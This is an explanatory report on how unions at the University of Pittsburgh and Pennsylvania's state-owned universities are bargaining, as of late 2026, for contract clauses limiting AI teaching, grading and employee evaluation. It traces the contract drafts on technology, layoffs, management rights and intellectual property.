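# Pittsburgh college unions and contract protections against AI

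## Who is negotiating, and how does a university union contract get made?

In September 2026, unions at the University of Pittsburgh (Pitt) and at Pennsylvania's state-owned universities were seeking contract terms to stop artificial intelligence from replacing teachers or evaluating people's work. Franklin (2026) reported on the effort in *Professor Claude?*, an article published on September 22 by the local newsroom Pittsburgh's Public Source. Six days earlier, Pitt faculty had rallied outside a campus building before a bargaining session. The talks were still unfinished in early December.

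These unions want a collective bargaining agreement, a binding written contract between an employer and a union on pay, hours and working conditions. It covers a defined group of jobs, called a bargaining unit, and applies to everyone who holds one of them, including people who never joined the union.

### Pitt's faculty, staff and graduate workers

The United Steelworkers (USW) represents faculty, staff and graduate workers at Pitt, but each group is a separate unit that negotiates its own contract. Most of the union's 850,000 workers are in industries such as metals, paper and rubber, but a growing number work in higher education.

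The faculty organized first, voting for the union in October 2021. The University of Pittsburgh's undated web page *Collective Bargaining Agreements* puts their bargaining unit at approximately 3,500. This employer count is a better guide than the "more than 3,000" in the United Steelworkers' 2024 press release, *Pitt Faculty Ratify First Union Contract*, or the 3,400 that Schackner gave a few weeks earlier in *University of Pittsburgh, Steelworkers reach tentative agreement on 1st faculty labor contract*. The unit includes full-time and part-time faculty, with and without tenure, and librarians, on the Pittsburgh, Bradford, Greensburg, Johnstown and Titusville campuses. The faculty's first contract expired on June 30, 2026, so they are now bargaining for a successor.

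The staff unit is larger, at about 6,000 people, according to its bargaining chair, who was interviewed in *Pitt staff union members to get 2.5% wage increase* (Stepler, 2025). Its members include lab managers, academic advisors and teachers at the university's child-care center. Staff were organizing by early 2022 and have been negotiating a first contract since January 2025. Pitt periodically posts a list of names, and anyone not on it is outside the unit.

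Graduate workers at Pitt lost a union election in 2019 by fewer than 40 votes (Public Source, 2024), then won easily in 2024. The Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board finished counting the ballots on November 22, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt Grad Student Union Vote Count Results* (2024). *Five Years After Failed Vote, Pitt Grad Students Unionize* (Franklin, 2024) reported that more than 1,000 people voted, so the unit had at least that many members. Talks began in February 2025, but there is no sign that they have produced a contract. Franklin still counted graduate students among those seeking contract protections in September 2026. Pitt's web page of agreements, which includes even a unit of about ten maintenance workers at Greensburg, lists none for graduate workers or staff.

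A first contract takes longer to negotiate than a successor contract. The faculty can start from existing text and argue about changes, but staff and graduate workers have to settle every article, from discipline to holidays, for the first time. Any proposals they make on AI compete for attention with all the other articles.

### The state-owned universities

Pitt is a state-related university. It receives an annual appropriation from the state legislature, but it has its own board of trustees and negotiates its own contracts, so a clause in one of them would bind only Pitt. The universities of Pennsylvania's State System of Higher Education (the State System) are state-owned, and the System bargains as a single employer for all of them. A clause in its faculty contract would apply at every State System university. The Public Employe Relations Act of 1970 (PERA) governs bargaining at both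 Pitt and the State System.

The Association of Pennsylvania State College and University Faculties (APSCUF) negotiates with the State System. It has bargained for faculty since the early 1970s and is much older than the unions at Pitt. APSCUF (2026) puts its membership at about 5,000 faculty and coaches on 14 campuses. The campuses nearest Pittsburgh are California to the south, Slippery Rock to the north and Indiana to the northeast. California, Clarion and Edinboro are now a single university, Pennsylvania Western.

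APSCUF is negotiating new contracts for faculty and coaches, whose separate four-year contracts both expire on June 30, 2027. Talks began on August 7, 2026, for coaches and on August 12 for faculty (WDAD, *Contract Talks Begin for Faculty at State System Schools*, 2026). The faculty contract stays in effect while negotiations continue, so APSCUF's members have much more time than Pitt's faculty, whose contract has already expired.

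### How a contract gets made

Pitt faculty's first contract took more than two and a half years from the union vote in October 2021 to ratification. On February 3, 2022, the faculty elected a 62-person Council of Representatives from all schools and campuses, and a week later the council picked 15 of its members as a bargaining committee. The Pitt News' *Pitt faculty union elects bargaining committee, begins negotiating with administration* (2022) dates the first session to late February. Pitt hired the law firm Ogletree Deakins for the talks. The student newspaper also cited a Bloomberg Law average of 466 days from election to first contract in education, which would have meant a deal by February 2023, but the Pitt contract took about twice as long.

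The parties bargain article by article. An article is a chapter of the contract on one subject, such as layoffs or evaluation, and it begins as a proposal, which is nonbinding draft text that one side gives the other. When the union surveyed faculty on their priorities, pay for the lowest earners and job security ranked highest. The union also wrote most of the early drafts. By the fifth session, in spring 2022, it said it had submitted 11 written proposals and the administration had submitted one, according to Troy, in *Pitt faculty union, administration dispute bargaining unit size*. The parties also disagreed about who belonged in the bargaining unit, and the union accused Pitt of trying to disqualify 600 people from it.

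The other side answers with a counterproposal, its own rewrite of the draft. Pitt publishes its side of the current staff talks, and the article on seniority (how Pitt counts an employee's length of service) shows how slow the exchange can be. The union proposed the article on December 18, 2025, and the two teams took it up at ten sessions before agreeing on June 26, 2026, according to the session log in the University of Pittsburgh's *Updates* (2026). One of the versions they exchanged, the University of Pittsburgh's *Seniority (Staff)* (2026), dates from May 21 and is about a page long. Its edits are mostly single words. One concerned whether employees lose seniority after 18 or 24 months of layoff. In a footnote, Pitt made its offer on that point conditional on the union accepting Pitt's wording in another article, on the right of laid-off staff to return.

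Either side can also refuse to engage with a draft. In March 2025 the graduate union proposed an article on academic freedom, and Pitt's negotiators rejected it in April and again in May, according to the union's account in Public Source's *Gagging Academia*. In July the union proposed a version called "Just Cause in the Exercise of Professional Judgment", which left out the phrase "academic freedom". Pitt rejected that version in August. Its spokesperson said academic freedom does not apply to graduate students because they are not faculty. The union's bargaining chair replied that many of them are instructors of record, who are officially appointed to teach a course and responsible for its grades, and that they write their own lectures and tests. In October the union resubmitted the July text unchanged.

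Late in the talks, the teams often stop trading single articles and start trading package proposals, groups of articles that the other side must accept or reject as a whole. The University of Pittsburgh (2024) offered the faculty a package of seven articles on March 29 of that year: compensation, benefits, leaves, layoffs, shared governance, management rights, and a ban on strikes and lockouts. The staff talks have also reached this stage. Pitt offered a six-article package on November 16, 2026, and the union answered on November 24 with six articles on much the same subjects, again on condition that Pitt accept all of them. Packages make it hard for outsiders to tell how close any one article is to agreement, because a team may be content with the wording on technology but withhold its agreement to get a better offer on layoffs.

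Pitt's 2024 package already contained much of what the union later celebrated, including a $60,000 minimum salary for most full-time faculty. The sticking point was a "savings clause" that would have let Pitt delay or withhold raises if its state appropriation or expected enrollment fell significantly, or if the appropriation never came. Melinda Ciccocioppo, a psychology lecturer who organized for the union, told The Pitt News (*Pitt Faculty Union votes to ratify first labor contract with University*) that the administration gave up this language after a protest and a full day of swapping proposals. The first-year raise for full-time faculty also changed, from the 4 percent Pitt had offered to a flat $3,900, which is more than 4 percent for anyone earning under $97,500.

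When both teams accept the text of an article, they have a tentative agreement on it. Pitt states on its proposals that no tentative agreement becomes final until the parties have settled the full contract and the union's members have ratified it. Until then the teams can reopen an agreed article, as Pitt and the staff union did in April 2026 when they revised the one on discipline and discharge. Tentative agreements can also accumulate for a long time without producing a contract. In the faculty talks, the two sides reached many on non-economic subjects while pay and benefits remained unsettled, and the union eventually filed unfair labor practice charges accusing Pitt of delay, according to The Pitt News' *United Steelworkers cite delayed bargaining with faculty in unfair labor practice charges*. By September 2023 the union's pay proposal had gone a year without a response, according to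 a union statement that Jones quoted in the *University Times*, Pitt's own newspaper.

Some terms can take effect before the full contract is settled if both sides sign a memorandum of understanding. Graduate workers didn't get a raise at the start of the 2025–26 academic year because, Pitt's provost said, state law bars changes in pay during negotiations unless both parties agree. In December 2025, Pitt signed memorandums with the graduate and staff unions for 2.5 percent raises, backdated to September for graduate workers and August for staff. The Pitt News' *Staff and graduate student unions receive 2.5% raise after months-long bargaining process* quotes some members who were relieved and others who thought the raise was too small. On September 1, 2026, the staff union turned down a similar offer for the following year because it preferred to settle pay in the contract.

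The faculty and Pitt reached a deal on the whole contract on April 25, 2024, according to University Times' *Reaction to tentative union pact mostly positive, with questions*. The union called this a "tentative agreement" too, although it covered every article. The Pitt Faculty Union's notice to faculty, *WE HAVE A TENTATIVE AGREEMENT!*, gives the rules for the vote that followed. Only people in the unit who had signed a membership card by May 1 could vote. Voting ran online from May 3 to May 10, and a simple majority of valid ballots would decide the result. If members had voted no, the bargaining committee would have had to resume negotiations.

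Union members voted yes by 98.3 percent, on a turnout of 88.4 percent. Both figures count only members, not all of the roughly 3,500 people in the unit, and the union did not say how many had signed cards. That number hardly matters for the contract, because the vote was so lopsided and the contract covers everyone in the unit, whether or not they are members.

*University of Pittsburgh faculty ratifies 1st union contract* (Schackner) describes a 94-page contract. It set a $60,000 minimum salary for full-time faculty, 18 percent of whom had been earning less, some as little as $25,000. Part-timers at the Pittsburgh campus would get at least $7,500 for a three-credit class, for which some had been paid $2,500. Faculty outside the tenure system won automatic renewal after a short probation, with exceptions mainly for lack of work, and Pitt accepted a limited list of reasons for layoffs.

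The last stage, grievance and arbitration, makes such promises enforceable. If a faculty member or the union believes that Pitt has broken the contract, they file a grievance, and the two sides try to resolve it internally. If they fail, the dispute goes to an arbitrator, a neutral outsider whose decision is legally binding. For tenured professors facing dismissal, a faculty panel or an arbitrator makes the final decision. The union had health and safety standards and anti-harassment rules, which Pitt might otherwise have kept as ordinary policy, written into the contract so that faculty could enforce them by grievance. Similarly, a university can rewrite its own AI policy, but it cannot change a contract clause on AI without the union's agreement, and an employee can take a breach of that clause to an arbitrator.

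The 2024 contract already addressed the unions' two current concerns by restricting layoffs and sharply limiting the use of student surveys in evaluating teaching. The union's summary of the contract does not mention AI.

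## What AI protections do Pitt's faculty and graduate workers want, and how has Pitt answered?

Franklin interviewed union leaders about the AI protections they want for an article with "AI teachers and evaluators" in its headline. Franklin describes a fear that AI will take jobs and upset the norms of teaching. The unions also want clarity, because universities in the region are still deciding what role AI should have on campus.

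It is unclear what wording the faculty and graduate unions have proposed, whether their proposals differ, and how Pitt has replied. The word "evaluators" could refer to AI that grades students' work or AI that assesses employees' performance, for example when Pitt decides whether to renew or promote them. The unions may want limits on both.

AI grading could take paid hours from graduate assistants, while AI performance review could affect anyone whose job or pay depends on a rating. For example, an April 11 offer to faculty from the University of Pittsburgh (2024) would have limited annual raises to full-time faculty who had performed satisfactorily the year before. The faculty unit also includes librarians and clinicians, according to the University of Pittsburgh, and a clause that covered only classroom teaching would do little for them.

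A Pitt committee identified both uses as sensitive more than two years before the September rally. The University of Pittsburgh's *Report Ad Hoc Committee on GenAI* (2024) recommended a policy on using generative AI, which produces text and images, in hiring and evaluating personnel and in admitting and evaluating students. The committee's first priority, though, was to choose good AI tools and make them available fairly across the university, and it wanted Pitt to adopt AI in teaching faster. It is unclear whether Pitt went on to write the policy on sensitive uses.

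The faculty union rallied outside Posvar Hall, in Pittsburgh's Oakland neighborhood, on Wednesday, September 16. Its contract had expired eleven weeks earlier, so members had many reasons to rally besides AI. The result of that day's bargaining session is unclear, and there is no confirmed date or result for any later faculty session.

### Claude on campus

The "Claude" in Franklin's headline is an AI assistant made by the company Anthropic. The news list on the University of Pittsburgh's *AI at Pitt* page includes an "institution-wide" rollout of Claude for Education, the version for colleges, and a partnership with Anthropic and the cloud computing business Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to *An Era of Fear and Uncertainty* (James, 2026), Pitt announced and gradually introduced Claude for Education between October 2025 and January 2026.

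Claude for Education is meant to help people study, answer open-ended questions, and give students and faculty other educational and organizational support. Pitt to the Point's *Claude AI Integration Announcement Provides Insight on Pittsburgh's Growing AI Economy* describes Pitt as the first university to build Claude for Education into its own AWS cloud system. Pitt can therefore choose its own settings and create its own applications, such as PittGPT, its in-house AI service. PittGPT also uses Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to AI models from several companies.

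None of these announced uses amounts to teaching a course, assigning grades or reviewing employees. But Pitt can build applications itself, so it could add a tutor for a large introductory course, or a tool that drafts grades, to a system faculty already use, possibly without a new supplier or purchase. A contract clause that covered only future purchases of AI products would not cover such a change. A clause on the use of AI in teaching, grading or employee reviews would apply whichever software Pitt used.

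The unions may also find it hard to learn what Pitt's agreement with Anthropic allows. In the essay, an opinion piece published by the Pitt group GAINS, James criticizes the university for giving too little detail about the project and not disclosing the contract's terms. GAINS added a note expressing enthusiasm for responsible AI in higher education, but it agreed that people at Pitt should have the relevant information when they decide how to use AI. The faculty and graduate unions could also request the contract's terms through bargaining. Pitt says it has answered a substantial number of information requests that the staff union made this way.

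Pitt presents its general approach to AI as permissive. Pittwire (2026), the university's news site, quotes one participant in Pitt's AI work as saying "We're not here to push a direction" and that the aim is to give everyone what they need to find their own. That offers some reassurance to a professor who doesn't want to use Claude, but an arbitrator could not enforce a statement of intent.

Pitt faculty held focus groups with 95 students on the Pittsburgh, Greensburg, Johnstown and Bradford campuses, and one of the study's leaders estimated that roughly 90 percent of Pitt students use generative AI in some form. That estimate is an informed guess, since focus groups are a poor way to measure a percentage. Even if the true figure is much lower, many faculty are already grading work that students produced with AI. A union contract can't change that because it binds the employer, not the students.

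### What Pitt has said in related disputes

Pitt's dispute with graduate workers over academic freedom suggests how it might answer them on AI. The union's first proposal covered research, teaching, learning and speech outside the university. Pitt refused it, Public Source reported, citing its own rules, which give faculty, not graduate students in the bargaining unit, "ultimate responsibility" for all teaching and research.

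If Pitt applied the same reasoning to AI grading, the professor in charge of a course would decide whether to use it, and the graduate assistant would have little say. This could create conflict between members of the two unions. A professor with 200 essays to grade might want Claude to do the first reading, while an assistant might depend on those hours of grading for part of a job. A clause in the faculty contract protecting professors' freedom to choose teaching tools could make the assistant's position worse, so graduate workers would need protection in their own contract.

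The same rule could also help the unions. If faculty are responsible for all teaching, a faculty member has to answer for every course, and Pitt would struggle to justify putting an AI system in sole charge of one. But the rule wouldn't prevent Pitt from asking one professor to supervise an AI tutor for a thousand students, which would threaten far more jobs than a course with no professor. A union that won only a promise of a human instructor of record for each course would still face that risk.

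Pitt has also claimed broad authority in its talks with staff. The management rights article in the University of Pittsburgh's *University Proposal* (2026), dated May 21, would leave the Board of Trustees with "entire management, control and conduct" of the university's academic and instructional affairs, among others. It would reserve for the university decisions on grading practices, new methods of instruction and who does the teaching. A clause on AI teachers or AI grading would restrict these same decisions. But the proposal is for staff, and Pitt may take a different position with faculty, who have a much stronger claim to control grading and teaching methods.

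Pitt has been willing to negotiate over technology with its staff union. In October 2025, eleven months before the faculty rally, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on an article called "Impact of Technology." That article would not apply to faculty or graduate workers, but their negotiators can point to it as a precedent.

### What the expired faculty contract covers

The faculty's 2024–26 contract restricted some uses of AI without mentioning it. If the next contract kept the same clauses and added nothing on AI, faculty would have real protection in some situations and very little in others.

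Many of the people who teach introductory courses such as statistics are outside the tenure system, and the 2024 contract gave most full-timers in that group longer appointments. The United Steelworkers list two years for assistant professors, three for associate professors and five for full professors. Instructors got one year unless their school or campus had its own policy. Appointments also renewed automatically after probation, which lasted three terms for part-timers, so Pitt couldn't let a teacher go just because it preferred an AI tutor.

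The renewal clause, however, had an exception for lack of work, which an AI tutor would create if it took over half the sections. The clause would therefore delay job losses more than prevent them. A full professor starting a five-year appointment would have a long time to adjust, while an instructor on a one-year appointment would have months. To close this gap, the new contract would have to establish that work doesn't count as lacking when an AI system is doing it. The limits on layoffs would need the same change if they allow layoffs for lack of work.

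The first negotiations made slow progress on faculty evaluation. The University of Pittsburgh's *Update April 13, 2024* (2024), which collects its reports on those talks, shows the two sides exchanging drafts on it in both May and June 2023. The final contract's limit on student surveys should apply however Pitt processes them, so a dean could not avoid it by having Claude condense several hundred student comments into a rating. But the limit would not cover an AI system that rated a professor from syllabuses, recorded lectures or the grades students receive, because none of these is a student survey.

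The two sides also exchanged drafts on workload that spring. AI could hurt faculty by adding to their workload, even if it replaces no one. If software does the first round of grading, a department might decide that an instructor can handle 90 students in a class instead of 45. A contract could prevent this by limiting the number of students, not just the number of courses. Faculty who want to keep the time AI saves them may get more from a precise workload article than from a ban on AI grading.

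The University Times' *Faculty union agreement sets $60,000 salary floor, outlines raises and much more* reports that the union called the 2024 contract article Pitt's first enforceable policy on academic freedom. The contract gave faculty "full freedom from interference" in research and in publishing their results, as long as they adequately performed their other academic duties. They could also speak and write as private citizens without censorship or discipline by the university, although the contract called for accuracy and restraint. A computer scientist could therefore publish research showing that Claude grades badly, and a historian could write a newspaper column attacking Pitt's agreement with Anthropic.

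These protections for research and speech don't settle whether a professor may refuse an AI grading tool that the department requires. That would depend on how far academic freedom extends to teaching and assessment methods. The same freedom might also protect a professor who wants to use AI when a union clause forbids it. Agreeing on such language may take a while. The University of Pittsburgh lists four drafts of an academic freedom article that it submitted between January and December 2023, plus two drafts of a side letter meant to explain the article's wording.

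The contract also did not change the faculty's role in shared governance, the system of committees and assemblies through which faculty help run a university. The rules of the university and its schools, campuses and departments define that system. Faculty could still use it to influence AI policy, but the contract gave them no new power there to block a tool they opposed.

Intellectual property may be the largest gap. An AI tutor for a particular course would work better with the professor's lecture notes, assignments and past exams, so it matters who owns them and whether Pitt may use them after the professor leaves. The union presented a counterproposal on intellectual property in April 2023. A year later, when the whole contract was up for a vote, one faculty critic told the University Times that the contract was "silent" on the subject. Pitt is evidently willing to negotiate over intellectual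 property, since it reached a tentative agreement on it with the staff union on April 14, 2026, less than a month after that union first proposed the article.

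## What has Pitt put in writing on technology in its staff talks?

Pitt's published proposals to the staff union are the best written evidence of how the university treats technology at work. They include the union's drafts only as text that Pitt has edited. Pitt usually makes its changes on top of the previous version, leaving old and new words side by side, so readers sometimes have to infer its current wording.

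The University of Pittsburgh lists technology among the topics of the session on March 13, 2025, two months into the talks. By the summer the two sides were trading drafts of an article called "Impact of Technology", and they reached a tentative agreement on it on October 15.

### Data, discipline and notice

The union's original text, which Pitt marked up on August 20, had three short clauses. Pitt's next version, *Impact of Technology (Staff)* (2025), dated September 11, makes small edits that would matter a good deal if an office used AI.

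The data clause commits Pitt to protecting employees' "personal information and data" in line with the law. Pitt already has to obey the law, but the contract would also let the union file a grievance if Pitt didn't. The clause also bars Pitt from sharing some information with outsiders unless the law requires it or the employee consents. This ban covered "data" in Pitt's August 20 markup, but in September Pitt changed the word to "personal information", which is probably narrower. A log of how an advisor handled 500 student questions is data, but if the names were removed, Pitt could argue that it isn't personal information and give it to an AI supplier. The article doesn't define "outside party", so the two sides could disagree about whether a cloud computing company counts as one.

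Pitt made a similar change to the discipline clause. The union wanted to stop Pitt from disciplining or firing anyone based on "data collection methods" that it had not disclosed in advance. Pitt replaced those words with "surveillance". Pitt's September 25 version has only the new word, which confirms the edit. Software that records how quickly each employee closes a request collects data, but a manager could argue that this is ordinary record-keeping, not surveillance.

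Under the notice clause, Pitt would have to write to the union about any technological change it was considering that "could affect" union members' work, and do so 60 days or more before making its decision. Pitt may have tried to remove this clause in September. In the September 11 draft, the clause is no longer numbered, and a new sentence elsewhere commits Pitt only to following its legal obligations to meet and discuss "as applicable". Under meet and discuss, Pitt talks with the union but keeps the final decision.

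The tentative agreement seems to keep the notice clause and drop the discipline clause. The University of Pittsburgh presented another version of the text on October 15, the day of the agreement. That version renumbers the notice clause from 3 to 2, most likely because Pitt deleted the discipline clause above it. It is unclear whether the teams edited the text again before they agreed, so this is only a good guess at the final wording.

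The October 15 draft also contains two sentences about the law, and Pitt probably meant one to replace the other. In the older sentence, both sides acknowledge that technological changes "are subject to" the duty to meet and discuss. The newer one repeats Pitt's September promise to follow its legal obligations "as applicable", which would let Pitt argue that a particular change requires no discussion. But the newer sentence would also let the union claim that Pitt must bargain, whereas the older one could be read as conceding that technology never requires more than discussion.

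If the discipline clause is gone, staff would rely on the separate article on discipline and discharge. The University of Pittsburgh's draft of that article refers to "just cause", meaning a fair and sufficient reason, and lets an employee have a union representative at an investigatory interview. An employee disciplined over an AI-generated report could argue that the report was wrong or that Pitt had obtained it unfairly, but that is harder to win than a case based on an outright ban on undisclosed monitoring.

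### If an office adopts an AI system

Suppose an advising office wants an AI system to answer students' questions about registration. The notice clause is broad enough to cover this, though it doesn't mention AI. The union would only have to show that the system "could affect" the advisors' work, not that anyone will lose a job. Pitt would have to give notice before it decides, while the union still has a chance to change the plan. The union could ask what the system will do, or propose a trial or retraining.

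Pitt could then go ahead as planned. The clause doesn't give the union a veto or guarantee anyone a job, the same hours or training. It also doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so a two-line letter naming the software might be enough.

Gradual adoption could fail to trigger the notice clause. Advisors might start using Claude on their own, or a supplier might add an AI feature to software the office already has. In either case there may be no "decision to implement" from which to count back 60 days. Pitt was introducing Claude for Education in the months after the October agreement. The clause did not bind the university then and still doesn't, because the full contract isn't settled.

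### Management rights and outside contractors

What happens to the advisors after those 60 days would depend on other articles, the broadest of which covers management rights. The University of Pittsburgh's *Management Rights [Package Proposal]* (2026), dated May 21, lists "utilization of technology" among the matters "reserved exclusively to the Employer". Pitt would have to meet and discuss such policies if the union asked and, "if applicable", bargain over their impact. The union might therefore be able to negotiate severance for the advisors, but not whether Pitt buys the system.

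The same draft would let Pitt "determine or modify the number, scheduling, responsibilities, and assignment" of staff. Pitt could cut the office from six advisors to three, or have the remaining three spend their days checking the system's answers. None of these rights would be open to bargaining or grievances unless Pitt broke an "express written provision" of the contract. Customs would not count, so even if human advisors had always answered students' questions about registration, that history would give them no claim to the work.

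Pitt would also control "the processes and criteria" for evaluating staff, so it could introduce AI performance reviews unless another article prevented it. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on performance evaluation in June 2025, before settling the technology article. The terms of that agreement would take priority over Pitt's listed rights, which apply "except as otherwise provided" in the contract.

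Pitt held this position for a long time. The University of Pittsburgh's *Management Rights* (2025), dated September 25, has the same wording on technology, staff numbers and evaluation. So Pitt was claiming exclusive control over the use of technology while it negotiated the technology article. The two positions are compatible because the notice clause would be a small, express limit on that control.

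The article on bargaining unit work covers who may do union members' current jobs. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Bargaining Unit Work (Staff) [Package Proposal]* (2026), dated June 26, Pitt keeps the right to subcontract "all or any portion of its operations" without bargaining, with a few exceptions. Pitt would notify the union of larger contracts for current union work and bargain on request. The threshold is apparently $250,000, up from an earlier figure of $10,000. The notice would have to cover the contract's purpose, rationale, estimated cost and expected effects on employees, which is much more than the technology article requires.

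These rules suit contracts for workers better than contracts for software. An AI system for one advising office might cost far less than $250,000 and still do the work of several people. If Pitt built the system itself on PittGPT, there might be no outside contract. Even for contracts above that threshold, the union would have limited power. Bargaining would have to end within 60 days of the notice, but Pitt could award the contract sooner, apparently after 45 days.

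The draft bars subcontracting that leads to layoffs, except for "legitimate operational reasons, including but not limited to" expected cost savings and better service. Since saving money is the usual reason to hire a contractor, the exception would cover most cases. Another sentence in the marked-up text would protect every employee from layoff, transfer or lower pay because of subcontracting. It contradicts the exception, so it is probably earlier wording that Pitt deleted.

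Pitt's draft would also let students, faculty, supervisors and other employees outside the unit keep doing work similar to union members' work. AI makes that permission more useful to Pitt, because a supervisor with a good AI system might take over questions that used to occupy two advisors, and Pitt could argue that this merely continues an existing practice. Pitt seems to have struck out earlier text that would have barred any expansion of the practice without the union's agreement.

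### Layoffs and shorter hours

The University of Pittsburgh's *Layoff (Staff)* (2026), a draft of June 12, lists five reasons for which Pitt could lay off staff. Pitt could easily apply two of them to the advising office. It could cite "lack of work" once the system was answering most of the questions. It could also cite "position elimination", which is hardly a limit, since Pitt itself decides whether to eliminate a position. The remaining reasons, such as a genuine financial emergency or the closure of a campus, depend more on events the union could check.

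Pitt would also have "sole discretion" to choose whom to lay off, weighing operational needs, qualifications, experience, performance evaluations and seniority. Seniority would be decisive only if Pitt considered employees equal on everything else. The University of Pittsburgh's *Layoff (Staff) (PM)* (2026), dated March 3, did not list operational needs. With that addition, Pitt could more easily keep a new advisor who was good with the AI system and lay off one with 20 years' experience.

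Pitt did improve its offer on layoff notice. The March draft apparently offered 30 days, but only "if possible". The May 5 draft offered 45 business days, or nine weeks, without that qualification, and the June draft kept the nine-week offer. If Pitt gave 60 days' notice of the AI system and sent layoff notices on the day it decided to go ahead, advisors would have about four months from the first warning to their last day of work.

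Laid-off staff would have a right of recall, apparently for 15 months, but only if their old position or a lower-level one in the same line of work opened up. This would help after a temporary budget cut but do little for people replaced by software, because Pitt would have no reason to reopen their positions. Laid-off staff could also apply for other jobs at Pitt. The university would send them a link to its careers site and guarantee them an interview for any vacancy for which it judged them well qualified.

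AI may take over part of a job more often than all of it, and in those cases the article on "work effort", the share of a full-time job an employee works, would matter most. The University of Pittsburgh's *Work Effort Changes (Staff)* (2026), dated July 23, would let Pitt reduce or increase an employee's hours without consent for reasons "including but not limited to" lack of work. Pitt would have to give 30 days' notice, less than half of what it offered for layoffs. If the AI system took over a third of the questions, Pitt could move every advisor in the office to two-thirds time instead of laying anyone off.

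The union could file a grievance over a cut in hours only if Pitt's stated reason was "untrue", not if it was too weak to justify the cut. So if Pitt blamed a lack of work and the workload had fallen by 5 percent, the union apparently could not object to a 30 percent cut. Earlier wording, which Pitt seems to have deleted, would have let anyone facing a cut that large choose to be laid off instead.

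None of these four drafts mentions AI. A separate draft dated April 2, the University of Pittsburgh's *Intellectual Property (Staff)* (2026), would stop Pitt from using employees' scholarly work or course materials to develop or train "AI Systems" without their written permission. It is unclear whether the April 14 tentative agreement includes this clause. If it does, staff who teach could refuse to let Pitt build an AI tutor from their lecture notes, though Pitt could still build one from other material.

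### Where the staff talks stood after November 24

Pitt has made new proposals on all four of these open articles since the summer, so its numbers and exceptions may have changed. It presented new versions of the articles on management rights and work effort on September 22, and of those on layoffs and bargaining unit work on October 9. Its November 16 package included all four, along with articles on job changes and provisional periods (probation for new employees).

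The union had been linking these subjects since August 12, when it presented them as a package with hours of work. The teams settled hours of work separately on October 30. All four articles were still open on November 24, when the union's reply covered them again. Pitt presented another version of the work effort article that day, along with counterproposals on severance and teaching. Severance, which the union did not propose until September 1, could decide what someone gets if AI eliminates a job.

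By then the two sides had tentatively agreed on about 20 articles, some as brief as the preamble. Pitt's session log shows no tentative agreement on grievance and arbitration, the article staff would need to enforce the technology clause. The next session was due on December 9.

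## What do faculty at the state universities want, and where do their talks stand?

Leaders of APSCUF, the state universities' faculty union, also want AI protections in their next contract. Franklin interviewed them about this in September 2026. Neither an AI proposal from the union nor a reply from the State System appears to be public.

The best guide to what APSCUF might ask for is the advice of its national affiliate, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). In *Key Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AFT president Randi Weingarten writes that AI "can never replace the expertise, curiosity and intelligence of human teachers". She wants unions to help write AI policy and safeguards to stop AI companies from using teaching materials without a license. She also sees benefits in AI and wants teachers and students to learn to use it well. AFT (2026) offers its affiliates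 an optional contract template, updated in May, which APSCUF can adapt. It has sections on intellectual property, job security, workload, shared governance of AI policy and a right to audit generative AI systems.

It is also unclear which AI tools the state universities use in teaching or evaluation, and what rules they have set. The current faculty contract, APSCUF and the Pennsylvania State System of Higher Education's *Agreement* (2023), gives the union a way to find out. It requires the System to provide records that APSCUF needs for negotiations, but not to compile new ones. Those records would probably include any existing agreement with an AI company.

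### The talks so far

The first faculty session, in August, dealt only with how the negotiations would run and ended without a date for the next one, WDAD reported. On December 1 the teams were still discussing conduct and procedures. The State System also presented financial information that day. APSCUF's president, Kenneth Mash, said that in the presentation the System treated the union's team "like we did not know anything about higher education". He hoped this was only "a bump in the road" but warned the System's chancellor against trying to bully members. APSCUF said the next session would be on December 14.

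Procedures are still on the agenda after nearly four months, so the two sides have probably not exchanged any text on AI. The current contract expires in June 2027, but the talks may well run past that date. The current contract took effect on July 1, 2023, but its text is dated April 11, 2024, more than nine months later. If this round runs equally late, APSCUF's members might not have a signed AI clause until spring 2028.

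Until then, faculty are covered by the existing contract. It was written with human substitutes in mind, such as graduate students and administrators, and its protections against AI are uneven.

### Could a university let AI teach a course?

The contract bars universities from assigning union members' work "to another person", with a few narrow exceptions. Undergraduates may never do this work, and graduate assistants may teach a lecture or laboratory only when the professor is in the room. Doctoral students can teach their own courses, but their number generally can't exceed 20 percent of the department's regular full-time faculty. To do this work, an administrator or other employee from outside the unit needs the approval of both the local union and the department's full-time faculty, who vote by secret ballot.

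An AI tutor is not on the list of exceptions, but it probably isn't "another person" either. A university could argue that the ban doesn't apply to software and cite another article that reserves "utilization of technology" for management. Pitt uses the same phrase in its staff proposals. APSCUF could reply that the penalty in the article containing the ban covers any workload "assigned outside the bargaining unit", whoever or whatever does it. The university's argument is somewhat stronger, because the contract forbids arbitrators from adding to its terms. APSCUF could settle the matter by getting the words "or automated system" added after "person".

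The university would still need an instructor of record. If it named a dean, the department's faculty could vote to reject that choice. An AI-taught course would therefore probably need a professor in charge. But as at Pitt, the university could assign one professor a huge class.

Even if APSCUF won a grievance, the remedy would be a payment to the department's professional development fund. The university would pay one twenty-fourth of a starting full professor's salary for each workload hour (roughly an hour of class a week) that it wrongly assigned outside the unit. On the pay scale in force in fall 2026, the payment for a three-hour course is about $11,450. The lowest-paid part-time instructor on the same scale would earn about $7,000 for teaching it, so a university would lose money by replacing that instructor with AI.

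If the AI system teaches 1,000 students, the penalty depends on how the teaching is counted. If it counts as one course, the penalty is still $11,450, far less than the roughly $176,000 that the lowest-paid part-timers would cost. If it counts as 25 sections of 40 students, the penalty is about $286,000, well above that cost. The contract lets an arbitrator decide how much workload is at issue when the two sides disagree. The instructors who lost their classes would not receive the fine in either case.

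Professors at the state universities have stronger grounds than Pitt's to refuse an AI tool. Their contract gives them freedom to choose "textbooks, audio-visual aids and other teaching aids", and an AI tutor that students use alongside a course is arguably a teaching aid. The same clause would protect a professor who wants to use an AI tutor, so APSCUF could not easily insist on a complete ban, which would weaken a freedom its members already have.

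The contract also has separate articles on intellectual property and distance education, so APSCUF could amend existing text to add a rule on who may train an AI tutor on a professor's recorded lectures. Pitt's faculty union has less to build on because its 2024 contract apparently left intellectual property out.

### Grading and class size

Grading is faculty work under this contract. The article on faculty duties includes "evaluating fairly and reporting promptly student achievement", and the ban on giving union members' work to undergraduates refers to that article. If a university shifted grading from professors to an AI system, the union would face the same argument over the word "person".

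The list of duties requires professors to evaluate students fairly, but not to read every essay themselves. If a professor chose to grade with AI, a student or dean could object that the grades were unfair, but they would have to show a problem with the grades.

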